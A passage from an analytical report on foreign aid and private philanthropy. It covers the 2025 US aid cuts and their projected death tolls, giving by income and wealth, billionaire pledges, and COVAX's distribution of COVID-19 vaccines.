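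Services for people not yet on treatment suffered more. *Global AIDS Brief* (2026), from the United Nations agency UNAIDS, reports early data from 62 countries showing a 38 per cent fall in the number of people taking drugs that prevent infection. *US actions harm global efforts to prevent and treat HIV* (Ungar, 2026) describes a survey of 166 groups that PEPFAR had funded, in which cancelled awards closed more than 1,700 clinics and other sites and eliminated over 16,000 full-time jobs. Most of the surveyed groups that had served sex workers, gay men or people who inject drugs had permanently ended at least one service for them. Fewer than a quarter of the groups contacted replied, and the worst hit may have had no one left to answer.

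### Projected and observed deaths

The widely quoted death tolls from the aid cuts are projections. Researchers estimate how many lives a dollar of aid saves, or how death rates vary with aid, and apply that estimate to the cuts.

The Center for Global Development (2025) estimated deaths from the cuts by assuming that American health aid saves one life for every $3,457. Health spending was $3.1 billion lower in 2025 than in 2024, which implies about 900,000 deaths. But spending in 2024 was unusually high, and the fall from 2023 was only $0.8 billion, which implies about 255,000 deaths. Including humanitarian aid gives a range of 500,000 to 1 million. The calculation assumes that officials cut useful and useless spending alike and that nobody else replaced the lost money. The Center calls any such estimate "guesswork" until better data are available.

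*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) compared death rates in 133 countries that had received different amounts of USAID money per person. It then simulated an 83 per cent cut in 2025 and a possible complete end to USAID funding from 2026, and projected 14 million extra deaths by 2030. A 2026 study covers cuts by all donors. Its severe case assumes, among other things, that in 2026 American aid is 56 per cent below its 2023 level and German aid 36 per cent below (CIDRAP, *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*). Its mild case assumes that aid keeps falling at the earlier, slower rate (HIV i-Base, *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths*).

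| Projection | Cuts covered | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| ImpactCounter's *PEPFAR Program Impact Tracker* | PEPFAR, first year | 176,000 |
| Center for Global Development | American health and humanitarian aid, 2025 | 0.5–1.0 million |
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | USAID, 2025–30 | 14 million (8.5–19.7 million) |
| 2026 study, mild case | All donors, to 2030 | 9.4 million (6.2–12.6 million) |
| 2026 study, severe case | All donors, to 2030 | 22.6 million (16.3–29.3 million) |

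Projections of HIV deaths from the cuts to PEPFAR already look too high. A March 2025 calculation, based on lives saved per dollar, gave about 200,000 deaths a year. After seeing the treatment data, the Center for Global Development expected the number to be considerably lower. The Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity that works on drug supply, had suggested in July 2025 that there might be 30,000 deaths over five years.

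UNAIDS's model estimates that 570,000 people died of AIDS in 2025 (range 440,000 to 740,000), down from 600,000 the year before. Frontline AIDS's *UNAIDS report raises urgent questions* warns that with testing down by nearly a quarter, more people may be dying without a diagnosis. People who stop treatment can also take years to die, and most people who caught HIV in 2025 will still be alive in 2030.

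Direct evidence of deaths is local and incomplete. Deaths from malnutrition rose in northern Nigeria, Somalia and the Rohingya refugee camps near Myanmar, and deaths from malaria rose in northern Cameroon, all places where supply deliveries had broken down. This is enough to reject the claim that "no one has died" because of the cuts, which Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, made at a hearing in May 2025, according to Capital & Main. A total in the hundreds of thousands is plausible, but this evidence cannot confirm it.

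The figure of 14 million needs more caution because it assumes a complete end of support, which has not happened, as Congress has kept funding global health. In CNN's *One year on from dismantling of USAID*, Lee Crawfurd, an economist at the Center for Global Development, likewise cautioned that the 2026 study left out help from charities and recipient governments, but he thought it was probably right that people would die in large numbers.

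### The case for the cuts

Defenders of the cuts argue that aid had made poor countries dependent. In 2024 foreign money paid for 90 per cent of HIV treatment in western and central Africa, and some governments had little reason to pay for it themselves while Washington did. Events in 2025 partly support this argument. International funding for HIV fell by 18 per cent, but total funding fell by only 6 per cent because some governments spent more, according to The Financial Express's *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls 18%*.

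Not every government could replace the lost American aid. Nigeria quickly found an extra $200 million for health, which was exceptional for a country at its income level, but American health aid to Nigeria may have fallen by about $500 million. Governments also spent the new money on treatment and let prevention programmes lapse. Announcing a schedule of cuts years ahead would have tested, without interrupting anyone's drugs, whether countries could pay for themselves.

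Another complaint is waste. The State Department estimated in September 2025 that only about 40 per cent of its health aid paid for supplies and frontline health workers, and that the rest went on technical advice, management and overheads. Large American contractors took a big share, and supporters of aid had complained about them for years. But the other 60 per cent also included data systems and supervision, without which drugs run out or go missing. Internal estimates put the cost of closing USAID at up to $6 billion. The White House also publicised small grants that sounded absurd, including $47,000 for an opera about a transgender woman in Colombia, which had come from the State Department, not USAID.

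The administration's broadest argument is that American taxpayers owe help to Americans first, and that aid should make the country safer and richer. Most voters would accept some version of that. But PEPFAR's founders also appealed to the national interest, and they used it to justify spending more, so the argument does not settle how much to give. The money saved was also too little for most Americans to notice a difference.

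### Country agreements and the next Congress

The State Department is replacing PEPFAR's old system with five-year agreements with individual governments. The United States planned to keep paying in full for drugs and frontline health workers in 2026, then pay less each year as the recipient pays more. Kenya signed the first agreement in December 2025. The United States promised up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. At a conference in July 2026, officials from recipient countries welcomed more control but asked whether they would have the money and staff to keep services going, as Smart reported in *After US aid upheaval, State Department lays out a new global health*.

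The change has been disorderly. In July, 120 HIV awards run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were due to expire within three months and had no concrete replacement, according to *Millions who rely on US-funded HIV/AIDS programs face uncertainty* (Kent, 2026).

Another drug, lenacapavir, is becoming cheap. This twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV infection has an American list price of over $28,000 a year, but generic versions should cost $40 in eligible poorer countries from 2027, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). The United States and the Global Fund, which finances treatment for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria internationally, have promised to supply lenacapavir to 3 million people by 2028. By October 2026 it had reached 175,000 people in nine African countries.

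Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They can then write PEPFAR's lapsed provisions back into the budget bills and make officials explain in public why money went unspent, but Trump can veto the bills. Congress had already provided $6 billion for PEPFAR in 2026, and a larger sum would help patients only if the administration spent it. USAID, which used to deliver most of the programme, no longer exists.

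## Private giving and the very rich

Private donors could in theory have replaced the roughly $38 billion that the American government cut from its aid in 2025. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity that year, according to the country's standard annual estimate, announced in Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Charities working in international affairs received $33.0 billion of that, about 5 per cent. They received $1.3 billion more than the year before, an increase equal to about 3 per cent of the government's cut.

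One year is a short test, because many foundations set their budgets well in advance. The longer record matters more, since AI wealth will probably belong first to shareholders, who can give it away without a parliament's approval.

### American giving since 1971

| Year | American giving, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1971 | 2.1 |
| 2000 | 2.3 |
| 2012 | 2.0 |
| 2014 | 2.1 |
| 2021 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 2.0 |

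All these figures come from Giving USA, which revises its estimates, so small differences between years mean little. The figures up to 2012 appear in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Stubborn 2% Giving Rate* (2013), the 2014 figure in Giving USA (2015), and the last two in a summary by Foundation Source, a company that serves private foundations.

The American economy more than quadrupled over this period after inflation, and giving grew at about the same pace, so the income elasticity of giving was close to 1. At least for giving as a whole, this is good evidence for the constant-share version of the abundance assumption and against the rising-share version.

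The share has moved a little, falling below 2 per cent in the late 1970s and recovering in the 1990s, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2017). The economist John List attributes nearly 40 per cent of the variation to the previous year's change in stock prices.

Campaigns to raise the share of income that Americans give to charity have failed. In the late 1980s a coalition of charities and foundations started Give Five, which urged Americans to give 5 per cent instead of about 2. It had millions of dollars, national advertising and dozens of local branches, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that it produced no strong, measurable increase.

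Giving looks less steady as a share of wealth. Government We Deserve's *Today's Huge Wealth Bubble* puts American household wealth at 3.4 to 4.0 times GDP in every year from 1947 to 1996. By the end of 2025 it was $175.3 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Households; Net Worth, Level* (2026), or about 5.7 times GDP. Americans thus gave away nearly 0.6 per cent of their wealth in 1971 and about 0.35 per cent in 2025. Their wealth grew by $14.2 trillion during 2025, about 23 times what they gave that year.

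Like Norway's aid, American giving has kept pace with income but not with wealth. People seem to base how much they give mainly on their income.

The share did rise in an earlier period. Dickinson (1970), in *The Comprehensive Estimates of Philanthropic Giving*, found private giving grew from 2.1 per cent of national output in 1929 to 3.1 per cent in 1959. His definition is broader than Giving USA's and includes gifts between individuals, so the two series cannot be combined into one. Private giving to foreigners was 0.33 per cent of output in 1929 and half that in 1939.

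### How much goes abroad

International charities' share of American giving rose from 4.2 per cent in 2014 to 5.3 per cent in 2025. In 2014 they received $15.1 billion of the $358.4 billion that Americans gave, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *Americans Donated an Estimated $358.38 Billion to Charity in 2014*. Americans now give them about 0.11 per cent of GDP.

*Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid?* (Ainsworth, July 2025) suggested that private donors might soon give more aid than the American government. They did that same year, but only because official aid fell to about $29 billion.

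Giving USA sorts gifts by the type of charity that receives them, so it counts a church collection for a hospital in Malawi as giving to religion. Using a broader measure, the Lilly Family School of Philanthropy's *Trends & Themes* (2026) estimates that Americans privately gave $60 billion abroad in 2023, or 0.22 per cent of national income. That was nearly as much as official American aid that year. The Lilly Family School of Philanthropy (2026) counted $82 billion in private giving abroad from 47 countries, so Americans provided almost three-quarters of the total. After inflation, the total was about 2 per cent lower than in 2018, although most of these countries had grown richer.

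The narrowest count, in the OECD's *Trends in private philanthropy for sustainable development*, covers foundations and similar organisations that work on development. They spent $68.2 billion between 2020 and 2023, equal to about 9 per cent of official aid. Only $52.8 billion of it crossed a border. China, India and Mexico received more than a quarter of the total, mostly from their own foundations. The total also includes $5.0 billion that a Spanish bank's foundation lent in Latin America at market rates.

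Private giving to Africa grew while governments were concentrating on Ukraine. Between 2020 and 2023, philanthropic spending in Africa rose from $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion a year, and official aid fell from $51 billion to $45 billion. The increase in philanthropy offset about an eighth of the fall in official aid.

### Whether richer households give more

Studies of individual generosity often seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. A researcher can ask how likely people are to give, how much they give, or what share of their income they give. The share also depends on whether people who give nothing are included:

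share given by a whole group = proportion who give × average share among those who give

In an American spending survey from 2007, donors in the poorest group gave 4.3 per cent of their income and donors in the richest group gave 2.1 per cent. The table assumes, for illustration, that 30 per cent of the poorest households and 75 per cent of the richest gave anything.

| | Poorest group | Richest group |
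|---|---|---|
| Average income | $10,531 | $158,388 |
| Share given by donors | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Proportion who give (assumed) | 30% | 75% |
| Share given by the whole group | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Average gift, including zeros | about $140 | about $2,500 |

Poor donors gave twice the share that rich donors did. But including non-donors, the poor gave a slightly smaller share than the rich and far less money. All three comparisons are correct, so newspaper accounts can differ depending on which one they use.

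*Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions* (Meer and Priday, 2021) uses a survey that followed 10,665 American households from 2000 to 2016. Priday reports the main figures in EconoFact's *Are Rich People Really Less Generous?* (2020). Across income groups, households gave between 1.44 and 2.01 per cent of their income, with no strong trend. The poorest group at first appeared to give 33 per cent, but a few households, such as retired people with large savings and almost no income, distorted that average. The richest group, with an average income of $414,400, was 27 percentage points more likely to give than the poorest and gave 16 times as much money, after adjusting for age, education and other differences.

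Meer and Priday also measured how the same household's giving changed as it became richer. Giving rose by about 26 per cent when income rose from $60,000 to $70,000, an elasticity of about 1.5, and by 9.8 per cent when wealth rose from $150,000 to $200,000, an elasticity of about 0.3. The income result would support the view that people give a larger share as they get richer, but it is hard to reconcile with the flat shares. Households that start giving for the first time may inflate it, because any gift is a huge percentage increase from nothing. The weak response to wealth fits the national figures.

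The survey included only two observations of households with incomes above $2 million, so Priday used rougher tax data for people that rich. In those data, people earning $2–5 million gave 3.4 per cent of their income and those earning over $10 million gave about 8.6 per cent. This is the best evidence that the share of income given rises among the very rich. However, taxable income leaves out gains on unsold stock. A founder whose $10 billion stake grows by a tenth gains $1 billion but might report an income of $20 million. Giving 8.6 per cent of that income would be $1.7 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the gain.

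### Whether wealth makes people selfish

Four well-known psychology studies suggested that people of lower social class are more generous than people of higher class. The psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues reported them in *Having less, giving more* (2010). In one study, participants divided points worth money with a stranger. In another, they said what share of a salary people should give to charity. Piff argued that people with little money depend more on others and so pay more attention to other people's needs.

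Each of those studies had between about 80 and 155 participants. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) used surveys with up to 37,000 people to run eight tests of donating, volunteering, helping and trust. None showed that people of higher class were less generous, and most showed the opposite. Among 9,363 German households and 32,090 American ones, those of higher class were more likely to donate and, counting households that gave nothing, gave a larger share of their income. Among American donors alone, the share fell with class over most of the range, which is the same effect as in the table above.

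Later attempts to repeat Piff's work also failed. FORRT's *Having less, giving more*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records two larger studies from 2020 that did not reproduce his 2010 result. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* describes two failed attempts to repeat his later field studies, which had linked high status to unethical behaviour.

Rich people may exaggerate their generosity in surveys. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment*, avoided this problem by testing people who did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers wore a postal uniform and put letters addressed to someone else through the doors of 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. The rich households had average wealth of about €2.5 million and the poor ones about €27,000. Through the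 thin envelope, people could see a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a €5 or €20 note or a bank transfer card that only the grandson could use.

Rich households returned 81 per cent of the letters and poor households 38 per cent. Poor people need cash more, so the fairer comparison is between letters with the transfer card, which was useless to anyone who kept it. Rich households returned 86 per cent of those and poor households 48 per cent. Poor households also returned fewer letters the more weeks had passed since payday, which suggests that money worries explain part of the difference. After allowing for that and for the distance to a mailbox, the gap was still 31 percentage points.

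This is strong evidence against the idea that wealth makes people selfish. It is weak evidence that wealth makes them generous to the poor, because posting a letter takes about three minutes and the grandson was a middle-class Dutchman.

### Rich and poor countries

The comparison between countries goes the other way, with people in poorer countries giving a larger share of their income. The Charities Aid Foundation, a British organisation that handles donations, surveyed 60,443 people in 105 countries in early 2026 (Katanich, 2026, *Europe's most charitable countries*). Its *Donor Insights* reports that people gave an average of 1 per cent of their income in 2025. Africans gave 1.6 per cent and Europeans 0.6 per cent. Nigerians gave the most, at 2.8 per cent. In the previous year's survey, the average was 1.45 per cent in low-income countries and 0.7 per cent in high-income ones, with Japan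 last at 0.16 per cent.

The survey counts money given directly to people in need as well as gifts to charities and religious bodies. In a country with a limited welfare state, people may pay a neighbour's hospital bill themselves, whereas Germans pay for a neighbour's care through taxes and insurance. People in rich countries may therefore share more in total even though they give less privately. Giving was also much higher in countries where most people felt they belonged to their local community, and growing wealth does not obviously strengthen that feeling.

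Donors in rich countries send a larger share of their gifts abroad, according to the Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026). But the difference is modest. Civil Society's *UK drops to 75th most generous country in CAF rankings* (2026) reports that international charities receive 18 per cent of British donations, compared with 14 per cent worldwide. The British give 0.7 per cent of their income, so about 0.13 per cent of their income goes to international charities.

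### What billionaires give

The very rich increasingly determine how much Americans give. The share of donations from living individuals fell from 80 per cent in 1986–90 to 65 per cent in 2021–25, while the share from foundations rose from 7 to 18 per cent. The richest tenth of households own about 87 per cent of household-held stock, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), so a stock market boom mainly enriches people who can make very large gifts.

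Gifts of about $600 million or more totalled $19.2 billion in 2025 (Uchida, 2026, *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends*). That autumn, Forbes estimated that the 400 richest Americans were worth $6.6 trillion, $1.2 trillion more than a year earlier. The gifts were equal to about 0.3 per cent of that wealth, and counting smaller gifts would raise the figure. Bridgespan, which advises donors, has estimated that American families worth over $500 million gave 1.2 per cent of their assets in 2017.

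A few people give far more. MacKenzie Scott, who received part of the Amazon fortune in her divorce from Jeff Bezos, gave $6.65 billion to charities in 2025, roughly a fifth of her wealth. Several of the other large gifts that year went to the donors' own foundations, which could spend the money later.

In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett founded the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. More than 250 individuals and couples have signed it. The pledge is not legally binding and does not require signers to help the poor.

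The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, reviewed the pledge in 2025. Of the 57 American individuals and couples who had signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166 per cent after inflation. Only one of the original couples still living, Laura and John Arnold, had already given away enough to meet the pledge. The others can still do so in their wills, so the record of signers who have died is more revealing. By the institute's count, 8 of 22 American signers who had died had met the pledge.

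Estates can take years to pay out, so that number may rise. Paul Allen, a Microsoft co-founder who had signed the pledge, died in 2018. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that his estate was among the largest donors of 2025, with a bequest of $3.1 billion.

### How a fortune outgrows its gifts

Buffett's giving shows how hard it is for even a very generous billionaire to become less rich. In 2006, when he began giving away his shares in the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, he owned 474,998 of them, worth about $92,000 each, or $44 billion in total. By the end of June 2025 he had given away 58 per cent of the shares, worth some $60 billion when he gave them. But the price had risen to about $730,000 a share, so the roughly 198,000 he still owned left him with a fortune of about $145 billion.

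Over those 19 years he gave away an average of 4.5 per cent of his shares a year, while their price rose by 11.5 per cent a year. His fortune therefore grew by

1.115 × (1 − 0.045) − 1 ≈ 6.5% a year

To stop getting richer, he would have had to give away more than 10 per cent of his fortune every year. If he had given 1.2 per cent, Bridgespan's estimate for very rich families, his fortune would have grown almost as fast as if he had given nothing. The faster a fortune grows, the more its owner has to give away to stop it growing. A fortune that doubles in a year will still be larger at the end of it if the owner gives away 40 per cent.

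Because Buffett gave slowly, he was able to give $60 billion, more than his whole fortune was worth in 2006. A donor who invests well can help more people by waiting. But people who needed help in 2007 could not wait, and donors who delay may change their minds or leave the decision to their heirs.

American foundations face a milder version of the same choice. The law requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, and many spend little more, so in a strong stock market they can grow indefinitely.

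In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that he would give away nearly all his remaining wealth through the Gates Foundation, which would spend about $200 billion by the end of 2045 and then close. The foundation had spent about $100 billion in its first 25 years. The plan averages $10 billion a year, enough to cover about a quarter of the American aid cut of 2025. Official donors gave almost as much in 2025 as the foundation plans to spend over 20 years.

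### What private money can do

What foundations can do is a better argument for philanthropy than how much they give. DevelopmentAid's *Private foundations gave $68 Billion for development over four years, OECD finds* describes the usual case, that foundations can take risks that governments often cannot and can move faster when a new idea needs testing. They can also pay for work on diseases that drug companies neglect because the patients are poor.

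A vaccine against meningitis A is a good example. The disease used to cause large epidemics in a belt of countries from Senegal to Ethiopia, including one in 1996–97 that killed about 25,000 people. Big drug companies saw little profit in a vaccine for these countries. In 2001 the Gates Foundation gave $70 million to a project run by the health charity PATH and the World Health Organization. The two organizations asked African officials what they could afford, then found an Indian manufacturer willing to sell doses for less than 50 cents. Burkina Faso began the first national campaign in 2010. More than 300 million people have since had the vaccine, and meningitis A has almost disappeared from the region.

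Much of the money for those vaccinations came through Gavi, an international fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, rather than from the $70 million. The Gates Foundation helped start Gavi with a $750 million pledge in 1999, but governments now provide most of its budget. In both cases a private donor paid for something new and governments paid to deliver it widely, which works only while governments keep paying.

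Relying on private donors also leaves poor countries dependent on very few people. The Gates Foundation provided 28 per cent of the philanthropy that the OECD counted in 2020–23. Together with the Mastercard Foundation, it provided 63 per cent of the international philanthropy to Africa. African voters and parliaments would have had no say if either foundation had chosen to support American universities instead.

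When Mastercard went public in 2006, it created the Mastercard Foundation with a gift of about a tenth of its shares. The shares were worth roughly $500 million then and have since risen to tens of billions. The company gave them before most of that growth, so the foundation gained from it without needing further gifts. People who expect AI fortunes to help the poor might focus more on when owners give away their shares than on how much they promise to give eventually.

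How much private giving helps the global poor also depends on where the money goes. If the 400 richest Americans gave away 4.5 per cent of their wealth each year, as Buffett did, they would give about $300 billion, well above all official aid in 2025. But if they divided it among causes as Americans do now, international charities would receive only about $16 billion.

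## COVID-19 vaccines

Rich countries had no use for the meningitis A vaccine that the Gates Foundation helped pay for, so African countries did not have to compete with them for it. But in 2021, rich and poor countries wanted the same COVID-19 vaccines at the same time.

In other respects the conditions for sharing were good. Rich countries stood to gain from ending the pandemic everywhere, because new variants could spread from any country and outbreaks abroad disrupted trade. The vaccines were also cheap. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, paid an average of $5.79 a dose in 2021. At that price, two doses for a fifth of the roughly 665 million people in low-income countries would have cost about $1.5 billion, or about 0.003 per cent of the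 rich donors' yearly income. If the cheap-goods version of the abundance assumption is right, vaccines like these should have reached the poor quickly.

### The plan for COVAX

The World Health Organization (WHO), Gavi and CEPI, which funds vaccine research, launched COVAX in April 2020. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX would pool the money and sign contracts with several manufacturers before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Under each contract, COVAX had to buy a set number of doses if regulators approved the vaccine, and the company had to supply them.

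Pooling gave every member a kind of insurance. A COVAX member had a claim on the whole range of vaccines, so it could still get doses if one failed, while a country that had ordered only that vaccine would have none. A buyer acting for some 190 countries could also expect good terms.

COVAX would then divide the doses among countries in proportion to population. Every country would get enough for 20 per cent of its people, mainly health workers, older people and others at high risk, before any country got more. In principle, a nurse in Mali would get her dose from COVAX at about the same time as a nurse in Canada.

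### Advance orders, late money and export bans

Rich countries bought most of their vaccines directly rather than through COVAX. By August 2020 the United States had deals with at least six developers that entitled it to 800 million doses, while COVAX had a contract only with the Serum Institute of India. Britain ordered more than five doses per person. Canada secured nearly five full courses per person, according to a study described in *A Glimmer of Hope for Equitable Global Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines*, by the American consumer group CSPI.

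By January 2021, high-income countries had bought 4.2 billion of the 7.2 billion doses sold worldwide, or about 3.5 doses per person in those countries, according to the Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Weekly COVID Vaccine Research Update* (2021). Low-income countries had bought about 0.4 doses per person, and COVAX had 1.11 billion doses for all its members.

Governments had a reasonable case for these orders. Nobody knew in mid-2020 which vaccines would work, so governments ordered several and expected some to fail. Their money also paid for research and factories, and without it everyone might have waited longer for a vaccine. But companies could make only a limited number of doses each month, and buyers that signed early generally got theirs first.

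COVAX was late to sign vaccine contracts. It began raising money for poorer countries in July 2020 but had binding contracts for only 370 million doses by the end of the year. Gavi (2022), which ran the scheme, blames the lack of funds at the start. Cooper and colleagues are less sure, because COVAX had substantial money for months before it reached agreements with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson. They also doubt that it could have outbid rich countries even with more money early on.

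The low prices COVAX paid may have delayed its doses. Pfizer charged it about $6.75 a dose, compared with an average of $20.85 for rich countries, so a company short of doses had a commercial reason to serve rich customers first. Several people told the evaluators that manufacturers did this, though no company has admitted it.

Donors eventually provided a lot of money. COVAX and its sister programmes for tests and treatments raised $23.5 billion, two-thirds of it for COVAX, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’*. Rich countries were much less willing to let other countries get vaccines before them.

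COVAX relied most on the Serum Institute, the world's largest vaccine maker. In 2020 Gavi, with backing from the Gates Foundation, paid the company $300 million in advance to expand its factories. COVAX planned to get 64 per cent of its doses from the company in the first five months of 2021. In April, during a deadly wave of infections, the Indian government halted vaccine exports. Many people also believe that American limits on exports of vaccine ingredients slowed production elsewhere.

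India was itself fairly poor and facing mass deaths, and by October the Serum Institute had supplied about 867 million doses to its national programme. The halt therefore moved doses from some poor people to others. It suggests that putting citizens first during a shortage depends little on how rich a country is.

### Coverage and deaths

COVAX delivered 957 million doses in 2021, less than half its target of 2 billion. The 92 subsidised countries received 833 million, fairly close to the 950 million planned for them, but most arrived late in the year.

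| Income group | Fully vaccinated, 8 December 2021 | At least one dose, end of 2022 (approximate) | Deaths averted in the first year, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 80% | 66 |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 80% | 37 |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 65% | 22 |
| Low | 3.6% | 25% | 2.7 |

The figures for 2021 and for deaths come from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022), which excludes China. The 2022 figures include China and count people who had received only one dose, so the table overstates progress between the two dates.

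By the end of 2022, more than half of the people in the subsidised countries had completed a first course (Health Policy Watch, *COVAX vaccines helped avert 2.7 million COVID deaths*). Most of those people lived in lower-middle-income countries such as India. In low-income countries, only 36.1 per cent of people had received even one dose by the end of 2023 (RTI International, *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts*, 2025).

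Watson and colleagues estimated how many lives the shortfall cost. In their model, people of different ages catch the virus, fall ill, recover and gradually lose their immunity. For each of 185 countries and territories, they adjusted the rate of transmission until the model reproduced the estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in a normal year. They then kept the underlying transmission the same and changed the number of vaccinations:

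deaths averted by meeting a target = deaths with actual vaccinations − deaths with the target met

For each country below a target, they multiplied vaccinations throughout the year by the constant needed to reach the target by 8 December 2021.

By this estimate, vaccines averted 19.8 million deaths in their first year. If every subsidised country had fully vaccinated 20 per cent of eligible people, as COVAX intended, another 156,900 people would have survived. If every country had reached the WHO's target of 40 per cent, another 599,300 would have survived. In low-income countries, vaccines averted about 180,300 deaths, and meeting the 20 per cent target would have averted 81,750 more. Raising full vaccination there from 3.6 to 20 per cent of the population would have taken about 220 million doses, roughly 5 per cent of what high-income countries had bought by January 2021.

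The 599,300 deaths equal only 3 per cent of those that vaccines averted. Poor countries have younger populations, and young people are much less likely to die of COVID-19. Vaccines also averted more deaths per 10,000 doses in high-income countries (46) than in low-income ones (26). But the high-income average includes doses for those countries' oldest people, so it does not show that vaccinating a healthy twenty-year-old in Canada saved more lives than vaccinating a seventy-year-old in Malawi would have.

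The estimates for poor countries are very uncertain. When Watson and colleagues used officially reported deaths instead of excess deaths, their estimate of deaths averted in low-income countries fell to about 20,400, a ninth of the excess-death figure. Many deaths in those countries go unrecorded, so the true number is probably higher. The method may also understate the harm from delay, because the model multiplies a country's doses without changing the date it began vaccinating.

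### Faster than earlier vaccines

In COVAX's defence, poor countries had typically waited years for new vaccines, as Africans had for AIDS drugs. Rich countries began vaccinating in December 2020, and COVAX's first international delivery reached Ghana on 24 February 2021. Within six weeks of that delivery, it had sent 38 million doses to 100 countries. Cooper and colleagues call this a "historically short delay". COVAX also supplied 79 per cent of the doses that low-income countries received in 2021, so without it they would probably have had far fewer.

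This is a real achievement, but the comparison with earlier vaccines makes COVAX look more successful than it was. A wave of infection can pass through a country in a few months, and doses that arrive afterwards are too late for the people it killed. COVAX's deliveries were small and irregular for the first half of 2021, while the more dangerous Delta variant was spreading. The 38 million doses were also too few to protect even the most vulnerable people in 100 countries.

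### Once rich countries had enough

COVAX's designers had made no arrangements for donated vaccines. During 2021 many rich countries had more doses than their people needed or wanted, and donations made up about half of what COVAX delivered that year. In June the United States arranged for Pfizer to make 500 million doses for COVAX, and in September it doubled that number. The American government bought and donated some of these doses, and COVAX paid for the rest.

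Norway and Sweden, among the most generous aid donors, gave less vaccine per resident than some less generous countries. The United States gave or pledged 3.3 doses per resident and Australia 2.33, compared with 0.91 for Norway and 0.59 for Sweden, according to the Lowy Institute's *Pledged vaccine donations*. Having spare doses, or domestic factories that could make more, may have mattered more than a country's usual willingness to give.

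Some donated doses were close to expiry, and recipients refused them. By early 2022 COVAX had access to up to 4 billion doses, but demand was shrinking. RTI International found that donor pressure influenced COVAX's decision to keep accepting donations through 2022 and 2023, even as COVAX tried to get out of contracts for doses it no longer needed.

Weak delivery systems also kept doses from reaching people. By the end of 2021, COVAX had supplied enough for 22 per cent of people in low-income countries to have at least one dose, but only 9 per cent had received one. The late arrival of many doses explains part of that gap. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, health workers had to send vaccines very long distances, sometimes on several aeroplanes, and could rarely move them elsewhere if local people did not want them. In Senegal, rumours spread that the vaccines were part of a plan to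 limit African births, and demand had fallen by the time COVAX's supplies increased.

In June 2021 Gavi approved $775 million for vaccine delivery, but little of it reached countries that year. In 2022 COVAX's partners began giving intensive help to 34 countries with very low vaccination coverage. The share of people in those countries with a full first course rose from 3 to 28 per cent by May 2023, though larger supplies probably explain some of the increase.

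Rich countries shared very few vaccines while doses were scarce, and shared them freely once their own people had enough. Vaccines were cheap in both periods, but in early 2021 giving a dose away meant making someone at home wait. By the time rich countries had doses to spare, each dose did less good because many people in poor countries had already been infected. Proposals to share access to AI could face a similar problem, since software costs almost nothing to copy but the chips needed to run it may be scarce.

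### Patents and the Pandemic Agreement

Critics argued that patents made the shortage worse. *I Think From the Beginning the Ambitions Were Compromised* (Nunes, 2025) cites continued support for intellectual property rules that limited manufacturing. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and related rights for COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. In June 2022 its members agreed to a much narrower measure, which lets developing countries authorize companies to make and export COVID-19 vaccines without the patent holder's consent until June 2027. The measure does not cover tests or treatments. It came when vaccines were already plentiful, and no country appears to have used it.

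A broader waiver might not have helped much in 2021 either. Indian companies could copy AIDS drugs without help from the inventors, but a vaccine maker usually needs the original company's know-how as well as its permission. Brazil got both through agreements with AstraZeneca and the Chinese company Sinovac. These agreements provided 55 per cent of Brazil's doses by the end of 2021. Few poor countries could have done the same, since Brazil already had capable vaccine institutes and its government invested about $350 million in the AstraZeneca project.

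Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 to try to settle the terms of sharing before the next shortage. It is legally binding, according to WHO, but has not come into force. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments as they made them. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. In return, they would get samples and genetic data from countries that found dangerous pathogens.

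Governments left the detailed terms to an annex, and the agreement cannot take effect without it. They failed to finish the annex by May 2026 and gave themselves another year, as Buder (2026) explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. One dispute is whether the annex should include complete standard contracts for manufacturers or only minimum requirements, leaving the WHO to negotiate with each company. More than 80 countries proposed draft contracts in December 2025. At the September 2026 round, almost every regional group that spoke brought up contracts, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*.

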